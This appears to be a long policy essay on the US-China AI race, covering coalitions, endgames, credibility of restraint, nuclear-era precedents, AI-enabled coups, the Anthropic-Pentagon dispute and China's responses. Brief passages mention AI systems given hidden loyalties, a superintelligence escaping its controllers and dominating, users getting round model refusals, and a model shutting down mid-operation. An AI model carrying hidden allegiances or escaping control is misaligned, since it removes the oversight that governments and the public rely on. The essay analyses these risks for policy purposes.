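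Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump against slowing down. Parrack thinks the United States can accept a slowdown because its real advantage is in compute, which matters more than a few months of research. As AI improves, more chips mean more AI researchers and workers, so the country with the chips could speed up again later. This argument is persuasive as long as the export controls hold. By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was proposing principles for legislation and listing steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily, which its competitors can ignore unless a law requires them.

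### Would a rival come to terms?

Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would get a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. Anthropic likewise thinks talks on safety are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large.

A weaker party often does concede more, but Aschenbrenner's own precedent, nuclear non-proliferation, only partly supports his case. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union still rejected its terms and went on to build one. By the time of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, the Soviet Union had a large arsenal and helped write the treaty. The offer of civilian technology worked better on countries without the bomb, but not on all of them. India made the plutonium for its first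 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

Trying to win may also push the rival to race harder. Tegmark thinks an American race virtually guarantees a Chinese one. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a struggle for national survival helps create that struggle. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he complains that Amodei never explains how a small lead in models becomes military domination, or how China would react to an overwhelming lead.

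Some evidence suggests that American ambitions motivate people in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own specialist skills within a year. Liu wrote that he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race", and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. But he is one engineer, and his main reason was that other companies would go ahead without him. China had also set its goal of leading the world in AI seven years before Amodei proposed an entente, so the strategy did not start the competition. It could still intensify it, because the coalition has to reveal its aim years before it has the lead, which gives its rival time to build more, steal more or prepare to sabotage the coalition's data centres.

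### Who is in the coalition?

Amodei's essays do not list the coalition's members, but the supply chain suggests who they would be, because the United States cannot block sales of machines and chips it does not make. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, Japan supplies other essential equipment, South Korea makes memory, and Taiwan makes most of the best chips. Companies in these countries would have to give up sales to China.

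It is less clear what allies would get in return. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, every leading AI company is based in the United States. Allies buy American models, benefit from stronger cyber defences and help set international norms, but do not control the technology their security depends on. An ally might reasonably ask what would happen if a future American president cut off its access.

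Other proposals offer allies more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a public-private partnership in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. Access to advanced chips would be the main reason to join. In *An international project to develop AGI*, the research organisation Forethought suggests nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its chip factories. The founders would invest in a single project, own shares in it and ban all other frontier training on their territory. Other countries in good standing would also receive shares, and the rest would lose all AI-related trade.

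The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders. Allies would have much more influence than they have over American AI companies today. The United States has little reason to offer them that influence while those companies lead on their own, unless the Netherlands and Japan demand it in return for continuing to withhold chipmaking equipment from China.

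## What a state could do with a winning lead

Supporters of racing have written much more about getting ahead than about what to do next. A state with a winning lead in AI would have at least five options, or endgames.

| Endgame | Lead it needs | What the rival must accept | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause alone to work on safety | Longer than the safety work takes | Nothing | The lead runs out first |
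| Offer a share of the benefits in return for limits | Large enough that the rival expects to lose | Limits, inspection and second place | The rival doesn't believe the winner's promises |
| Stop others from building equivalent systems | Enough to find and disable foreign projects without starting a nuclear war | Foreign control over its computing | War, or a project that nobody finds |
| Keep a permanent margin without coercion | Over half of world output, and growth that keeps speeding up | A shrinking share of the world economy | Technology spreads and the rival catches up |
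| Create a single world authority | A decisive strategic advantage, or none if every major power consents | The loss of its independence | Tyranny, or an AI that takes over |

A pause for safety work only postpones the leader's choice of endgame. Once the work is done, the leader has a system it trusts, but its rival is still building one, perhaps carelessly.

A leading state might be tempted to stop everyone else from building advanced AI, because a single unsafe foreign project could undo its own careful work. Its methods could range from export controls to sabotaging or bombing data centres. It would have to keep policing indefinitely and watch more buildings as chips became cheaper, so it would end up with many of the powers of a world government.

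### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might become dominant without threatening anybody. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the idea that advanced AI could turn economic output into more workers, in the form of AI systems and robots, which would produce still more output. Growth would then keep speeding up, and a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

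Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and another with 40 percent, and k is such that the larger bloc's output would become infinite after 50 years. The formula must fail before then, but the larger bloc's output would be six times the smaller one's after 45 years and 51 times after 49 and a half.

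The United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought draws an analogy with Britain's rise in the Industrial Revolution and thinks leading in AI could raise the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

Copying is the main obstacle. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies would want to sell to them. German engineers might learn from American AI how to build robots in Germany, and those robots would then build more robots there. To prevent this, Washington would have to block sales that make Americans richer. Forethought thinks the most likely route is for a bloc of the United States and its allies to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending today's chip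 controls.

A country could also use space to make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system's resources while it was ahead might never lose its advantage. This is very speculative, and Forethought deliberately ignores the possibility that other countries would use force to stop such a country.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), simulated 4,000 contests between a leader and a follower. The gap tended to close in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Lengthening the head start from three months to 24 made gaps that large more common but hardly changed how often the gap tended to close.

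The simulations are better evidence that a lasting lead is possible than that it is likely, because these shares depend on the range of values Sytsma chose and are not probabilities. One parameter determines whether a technological lead reinforces itself. Sytsma drew it evenly from a range in which more than 60 percent of the values make a lead self-reinforcing, and runs with those values produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps.

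Sytsma also stresses that economic dominance would not by itself let the leader force others to obey. A rival could therefore accept a permanent lead more easily than the more coercive outcomes, as long as it trusts its nuclear deterrent to keep working.

### A single world authority

Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making body at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. A singleton would end the AI race because it would have no rivals, and it could enforce safety rules everywhere. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might impose one, or countries might create one by treaty.

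Its great weakness is that nobody outside it could correct its mistakes. If a few people controlled it, their victims would have no foreign power to turn to. Rendall and colleagues point out that if the people in charge lost control of their superintelligence, the AI itself might end up dominant.

### Why should the loser believe the winner?

A winner that offers its rival a deal must make a promise that it could later break safely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, and identifies two problems that make this unusually hard.

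A state that promised not to use a lead in AI to dominate others might break that promise after winning, for two reasons. First, the balance of power would change, so a penalty that looks large today might look trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. Second, a new president might not want to keep the promise, and even the president who made it might feel differently once domination became easy.

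Making a sacrifice now to show good intentions would not help much. An aggressive government would make the same sacrifice, since it would gain even more from being left alone until it was ready. Public promises put a country's reputation at stake, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and foreign governments would have little power to punish a winner.

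Patell and Guest see more promise in an escrow arrangement, in which the United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its word. This would work only if the United States valued the assets more than dominating its rivals.

The United States could instead try to build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. But users often find ways around such refusals, and China would have to check that nobody had altered the systems or was hiding others. Each system would also have to pass the restriction on to its successors. A restriction that nobody could remove would also be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong.

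The problem is easier if the rival is uncertain about what will happen. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 60 percent chance that it would use it to destroy their state. The overall risk of destruction is 15 percent. Suppose they also consider destruction ten times as bad as the war that attacking first would start, and are sure an attack would work. They should then attack if the risk is above 10 percent. American assurances would only have to lower the 60 percent estimate below 40 percent to prevent the war. If an attack had only a 50 percent chance of working, the threshold would be 20 percent, and China would hold back even without assurances.

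The best-known advocates of the race say little about this problem. Leopold Aschenbrenner does not explain what would hold the United States to the promise of non-interference he would offer China. Amodei writes that a coalition of democracies with the best AI could contain autocracies and limit their use of AI for repression. He also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and raises the possibility that autocracy will be unacceptable once powerful AI exists. Chinese leaders who read this would have good reason to doubt a promise of non-interference.

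### Attacking before the lead is complete

A rival that expects to lose and does not trust the winner may act while it still can. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing for a decisive military advantage brings a serious risk of war unless rivals misunderstand the stakes, are unaware of the project, or believe they can still win. Rivals are unlikely to overlook a project that needs enormous data centres or to misunderstand its stakes, and they can believe they will win only if the race is close. The long lead that supporters of the entente strategy want could therefore make an attack more likely.

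The rival might choose a limited attack, with cyber weapons or conventional missiles, and hope that the leader would rather lose some data centres than risk nuclear war. It would also have a reason to act early, because earlier restrictions on the leader generally worked better in Sytsma's simulations. In some of these, the follower tried to restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure once the leader's income was five times its own. A medium-strength effort prevented a hundredfold gap in about two thirds of the cases where the technological lead was not self-reinforcing, but in only 6 percent of those where it was.

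There are also good reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious point at which to strike. Rendall and colleagues add that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. They also fear that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war, which seems a more realistic danger than a surprise attack in peacetime.

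### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It tried to turn this lead into a permanent settlement.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator at the United Nations, offered to have the United States give up its atomic bombs. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, control uranium supplies, inspect and license all other atomic work, and spread the peaceful benefits of atomic energy. The plan would also ban rival bombs, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

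The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working. Five days later, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban the bomb first and discuss enforcement afterwards, with the Soviet Union keeping its veto.

Each side wanted the other to give up its protection first. Baruch said that a country giving up a winning weapon needed "more than words to reassure it". Yet he asked the Soviets to accept foreign control of their atomic industry in return for an American promise that still needed approval at home.

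Better terms might not have persuaded Stalin to accept the Baruch Plan. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American ones. Stalin's ambition and distrust both led him to refuse, so the episode cannot show how much a more believable promise would have achieved.

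The United Nations commission approved its report on the plan by ten votes to none at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and it never took effect.

Some Americans wanted to use force while their country was ahead. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a 1947 report in which the board that evaluated the Bikini atomic tests urged the United States to redefine aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider the proposal.

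The boldest public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the first Soviet nuclear test had ended the American monopoly. Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, said the country should be willing to pay "the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of its war college after he recommended a preventive war in an interview. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) gave the main argument for attacking, which was that America's effective superiority in atomic weapons would never be greater and would almost certainly shrink.

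Preventive war never became official policy. Truman later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." The United States also had military reasons for restraint, because its monopoly on the bomb did not give it a decisive strategic advantage. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs found that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of the country's industry but might strengthen its people's will to fight. Gentile also notes that, according to early postwar studies, the Soviet army could probably overrun much of Western Europe.

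The American atomic monopoly suggests that a rival may not accept terms just because it is behind. The Soviet Union refused even though it had no atomic bombs, whereas China is only months behind in AI and already has nuclear weapons. The monopoly is weaker evidence about whether the losing side would attack, since people in the leading country proposed the preventive war.

The comparison with the American atomic monopoly is weakest if advanced AI can rapidly improve itself. Atomic bombs did not help scientists design better bombs, so the Soviet Union could catch up in four years. An AI lead that kept growing would give the winner much more power than Truman had. A rival might have to accept the winner's terms, but would also have more reason to fear that the winner would break them. Truman's restraint is some evidence that a democracy with a great military advantage may choose not to use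 it. But a war in 1948 would have been terrible for the United States too, and a country with a decisive lead in AI might not face that risk.

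## Would an American-led AI order restrain itself?

Supporters of an American lead in AI often assume that the United States would use overwhelming AI power mildly and accept limits on it, so other countries need not fear it. For that to be true, the United States would have to show restraint abroad and probably also at home, where elections, courts and a free press limit what a president can do.

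A country can restrain its government at home without restraining it abroad. Victorian Britain had an elected parliament and a lively press, but ruled India without the consent of Indians. The United States was a democracy in 1954, when the CIA helped overthrow the elected president of Guatemala. But restraint abroad is unlikely to last long without restraint at home, because a president whom courts and voters could no longer check would have little reason to keep promises to foreigners.

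### Why a leading state might bind itself

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry set out the best-known theory of restraint abroad in his 2001 book *After Victory*. A state that has just won a major war can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or build institutions with them. Ikenberry thinks building institutions is often the best choice, because ruling by force is expensive and the winner's advantage will fade. The winner accepts limits on its power now in return for their cooperation and for rules that will still suit it when it is weaker. The weaker states agree because the institutions make it harder for the winner to dominate or abandon them.

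Democracies can make this bargain more believable because foreign governments can follow the arguments in Congress and the newspapers, lobby officials, and often see policy changes coming.

After 1945 the United States made about half the world's manufactured goods. It helped set up the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and NATO, which decides by consensus. When Charles de Gaulle told American troops to leave France in 1966, they left. Ten years earlier, the Soviet Union had used tanks to stop Hungary from leaving its alliance.

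The Cold War is an easy test of American restraint, though, because Washington needed allies against Moscow. The years after 1991, when the United States had no equal, are a better test. It kept its alliances and admitted new members that wanted to join. It also invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval and over the objections of France and Germany. The institutions made the war diplomatically damaging but did not prevent it.

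### If the leader no longer needs consent

Overwhelming AI power could remove the reasons for restraint in Ikenberry's theory. Suppose a leading country must either spend ten units of resources to force a weaker country to comply or give up four units in concessions to win its consent. A selfish leader would negotiate. If automated weapons and surveillance reduced the resources needed for force to two units, it would use force instead. And if its lead kept growing, it would not need rules to protect it in decline.

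Ikenberry expects a stronger winner to be better able to build lasting institutions, and weaker states to be more eager to join them, so his theory does not suggest that a large gap in power is bad in itself. But the winners in *After Victory* still had reason to expect their advantage to shrink.

The United States needs other countries' consent today, since its AI companies depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Allies therefore have the most bargaining power before an American lead becomes overwhelming. If they want votes in a joint project or guaranteed access to its models, they should ask early. Even an early agreement might not survive once America could make the machines and chips itself. The problem Patell and Guest describe, that a winner can safely break its promises, applies to promises made to allies as well as rivals.

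The remaining possibility is that Americans would hold back because they thought domination was wrong, or because their own institutions stopped the president. Both restraints depend on who controls the AI.

### How AI could concentrate power at home

Coups, like dictatorships, depend on people who might refuse orders. The Soviet hardliners' coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, which an automated army might have done.

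In the Forethought report *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. The table lists the three routes they describe, with the most directly relevant safeguards and an obvious difficulty for each.

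| Route | How it works | Proposed safeguards | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that leader | Principles for how governments use advanced AI | The government that must obey the principles may also write them |
| Secret loyalty | Someone at an AI company gives its systems a hidden allegiance, and the state then adopts them | Audits for secret loyalties, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers | Nobody can yet rule out a hidden goal in a capable model |
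| Exclusive access | A few insiders keep the best systems for strategy, persuasion, weapons and cyberattack to themselves | Sharing the best systems with several parties, and closer government oversight of AI projects | Wider access gives foreign spies more targets |

These safeguards are hard to combine with a race. A government that fears Chinese spies will want to limit access to its best model, even though wider access would help guard against a coup. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that winning the race would undermine American democracy, because a rushed, secret project would leave voters and Congress no time to decide who should control the result. They also suspect that no institution could reliably check the people in charge of a superintelligence, in which case the best hope might be "enlightened despotism".

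The argument that there is a risk of a coup depends on one project getting a decisive military advantage. If several companies had similar systems and the state bought from all of them, a coup would be much harder. A slower takeoff would also help by giving courts and legislatures time to respond. The danger is therefore greatest if one project gets that advantage quickly, which is also the scenario in which the race looks most urgent.

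Katzke and Futerman also suggest that a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. This would block the route of open loyalty. But someone has to choose the principles, and in 2026 the companies mostly do.

### Amodei's warnings

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is a leading advocate of a democratic lead in AI and one of the people it would empower. He ranks AI companies fourth among the potential abusers of AI, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. Companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but they could use their products to manipulate millions of customers. Amodei wants them to promise publicly not to manipulate customers, build up private stocks of military hardware, or let individuals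 use huge amounts of compute without accountability.

Amodei would let governments use AI for defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". This rules out domestic mass propaganda and mass surveillance. Existing law might not prevent the surveillance. Amodei thinks the American government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the constitution. Nobody could have listened to them all before, but AI could transcribe them and work out which citizens were disloyal. Amodei would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment.

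Autonomous weapons are harder to judge because democracies may need them for defence. Amodei mainly fears that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Oversight might have to involve Congress or the courts as well as the president. Within weeks of publishing these views in January 2026, he was in a public fight with the Pentagon over two of the uses he had discussed.

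### Anthropic against the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Their contracts allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI.

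The Pentagon did not want a supplier to have a veto over military operations. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for companies whose products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions, which would treat the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

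After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had applied the label under two laws. The courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. The government's whole written justification was a four-page memo, most of which it had stopped defending. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. It had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling the company untrustworthy, and was discussing work with Anthropic's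 newer model, Mythos.

In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the judges took seriously the danger that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes their view that the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

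In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

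### Who sets the limits?

The Pentagon has a good democratic argument, which is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, frames the argument in terms of reliability, saying that a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but an essential supplier should not keep control over lawful military uses of its product.

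This is a good reason to change suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch. It may also justify keeping Claude out of systems that contractors build for the military, which the Pentagon could not do just by ending its own contract. It does not justify Hegseth's ban on unrelated business. If the government can threaten a company's survival over a contract term, other companies will be less willing to refuse. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic stressed this danger in its request for a rehearing.

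The dispute is mixed evidence about American self-restraint. A judge ruled against the president on a matter of national security, and journalists covered the quarrel from the start. But the disputed restrictions were contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, and the Pentagon could avoid them by using another company's model. Buying from several suppliers protects the state against one company's secret loyalties, as Davidson and colleagues intend, but it also makes any one company's refusal less effective.

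A promise to stick to "lawful uses" of AI rules out only what the law forbids. In June a Senate committee approved draft rules that would require people to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and would forbid AI to decide on a nuclear launch. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft also urged the military to "maximize uses" of the technology, and was less specific about domestic surveillance than rival proposals. The office that would test the weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, while AI executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump.

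The government's continued interest in Mythos also suggests that Ikenberry's logic applies at home. Officials kept talking to Anthropic because it had something they wanted. A government that could build its own frontier models, or have AI systems build them, would have less reason to listen to the company.

### How other countries see an American lead

Foreigners can take only limited comfort from the dispute. Anthropic's surveillance restriction protected Americans, and its terms expressly allowed work on foreign intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, thinks the fight could not have happened in this form in Europe. But the European Union's AI Act would not have settled it, because the act exempts military uses.

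Polling suggests limited trust in the United States. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 37 percent trusted the United States, compared with 53 percent for the European Union and 27 percent for China. The results suggest that many people who prefer America to China do not trust either very much. However, people may answer a question about regulation differently from one about military dominance, and opinions may have changed since.

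Some formal allies are less trusting than other countries. In the same round of surveys, most people in Nigeria, Kenya and India had confidence in Trump's handling of world affairs, while most people in Germany, France and Canada did not. Allies have particular reason to worry because they depend on American protection. Shortly before returning to office, Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO member. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week after Trump quarrelled with President Zelensky. An ally that ran its defences on American AI could be cut off in the same way.

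Non-aligned countries worry more about access. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 close partners buy advanced chips almost freely and capped sales to most other countries, including India and even the NATO members Poland and Portugal. Trump cancelled the rule before it took effect, but a future president could impose a similar one.

Chinese open-weight models give these countries some protection, because a government that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. But it still needs chips, and the best ones depend on American technology, so many governments will probably buy from both sides for as long as they can. An American lead large enough to make the Chinese alternative useless would take away that choice and much of their bargaining power over how the United States behaves.

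## How China has responded to American strategies of dominance

An American lead in AI would hurt China more than any other country. Without waiting to see how much restraint the United States would show, the Chinese government has tried to reduce its dependence on American technology and make other countries more dependent on Chinese technology.

### Building its own chips

China was trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips long before the United States restricted them. It set up a state chip fund in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 industrial plan a year later. But Chinese AI companies kept buying from Nvidia, whose chips were better and whose software their engineers already knew. The American controls of October 2022 gave those companies, like their government, a reason to want a domestic supplier.

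In 2024 the Chinese government added 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) to its chip fund. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for mobilising resources nationwide to solve China's problems with high-end chips and basic software, according to Cao's *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (2025). That summer, soon after Washington allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20, Chinese regulators questioned the company about possible backdoors in the chip and discouraged Chinese firms from buying it. Some of the fall in Nvidia's sales therefore resulted from Beijing's own decisions.

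By July 2026 Chinese chips had more than half of the country's AI chip market, as Li reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026). But the most advanced models still depend on American hardware, which matters more for the race. Huawei claims that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Its next chip, the Ascend 960, is due in 2027. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) describes Huawei as still behind Nvidia's best but looking for customers in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt. Huawei partly compensates by linking many chips into large clusters, which use a lot of electricity, but China has plenty of it.

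### Rare earths and other retaliation

China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and some chipmaking equipment. It has learned to use its dominance in these and other metals as leverage, much as the United States does with chips.

In 2023 China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, a day after Washington tightened its chip export controls. After Trump raised tariffs in April 2025, China required licences to export seven rare earths, and a shortage of rare-earth magnets stopped a Ford plant in Chicago for a week that spring.

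China's boldest move came in October 2025, when it announced rules that would have required foreign companies to get its permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Officials would have reviewed requests involving advanced chips, or AI with possible military uses, case by case. The rules closely resembled American ones, which cover foreign-made chips if their makers used American tools.

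In October 2025, China announced wider export controls on rare earths, ten days after the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Within weeks, Trump and Xi agreed a truce that suspended both rules until November 2026; China's retaliation had thus got Washington to shelve an export control. China kept the licensing system it introduced in April 2025, so it can still restrict supplies to particular buyers.

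Restricting rare earth exports has the same weakness as chip controls, since shortages give other countries a reason to build their own refineries. But refineries take years to build, and a government in trade talks may care more about next month's supply.

China has also begun to treat American AI products as a security risk. In summer 2026 its industry ministry warned that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send users' location and identity data abroad without their consent, according to Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account run by China's state broadcaster.

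### Open models and the Global South

Chinese companies had their own reasons to release open-weight models, since many foreign customers who would not send their data to a server in China might run a Chinese model on their own machines. The government then found that these releases suited its diplomacy. Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. His speech, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), urged countries to encourage open source and warned against creating a new historical injustice in AI. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, centres for applying AI in partnership with groups such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

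In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, compares open models to Mao's civil war strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the Communists built strength in rural areas before taking the cities. He wants China to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI, "even at a loss if necessary". Di often exchanges views with officials, but this is a scholar's advice, not a statement of policy.

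China's open models have won it some unexpected supporters. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI's models had hacked his company that summer, and that the safeguards on closed American models had stopped his team from using them for defence. The team used an open Chinese model instead (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

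It is less clear how long Chinese laboratories will keep releasing models openly. Anthropic wrote in May that they were starting to keep their best models to themselves, and that businesses were slower to adopt open Chinese models than closed ones. Moonshot's plan in July to release Kimi K3 openly suggests that not every laboratory is following this trend. Open release is also hard to reconcile with official promises to keep AI under control, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards.

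### From a governance initiative to an organisation

Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls. The document called for AI to remain under human control. It also opposed exclusive groups that would hold back other countries' development, which is roughly how the entente strategy looks from Beijing. In July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, China issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

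Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to DW, 12 of the signatories are Asian and 10 are African, and the others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia. No major Western democracy joined. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony and called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) nevertheless describes WAICO as an attempt to shape the rules from outside the UN system, although Xi told the conference that the UN should play an important role.

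In November, Washington began requiring extra chip licences for five countries, including two of the founders, Indonesia and Brazil. The Commerce Department cited smuggling, but the decision will help China present itself as the more generous partner. Pakistan, another founder, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

Nothing Xi announced in Shanghai would limit the training of advanced models. So far, WAICO looks more like a way to share AI and gather support than to restrain anyone.

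### Xi at the White House

On 24 September 2026, Xi said at the White House that China and the United States, as major AI powers, had both the ability and the responsibility to develop AI well and manage it. He wanted AI's development to be "始终受控于人、造福于民" (always under human control and of benefit to the people), according to the Chinese text, *在白宫欢迎仪式上的致辞* (2026). That morning, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) took Xi's words as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries.

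Roytburg points out that Xi's line closely echoed speeches at the Security Council the day before. But the idea was already established policy. Xi had said almost the same thing in Shanghai in July, and the 2023 initiative also contained it. In Shanghai he was more specific about the danger, saying that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against loss of control (失控).

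He did not propose slowing down in either speech. In Shanghai he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. In Washington he said that competition between the two countries should be a race in which each tries to catch the other, not a fight with a winner and a loser. He also wants something in return for cooperation. In July he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI (China's State Council 2026, official English wording), and one of his main requests in September was looser chip controls.

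### Replies to Anthropic and to *Superintelligence Strategy*

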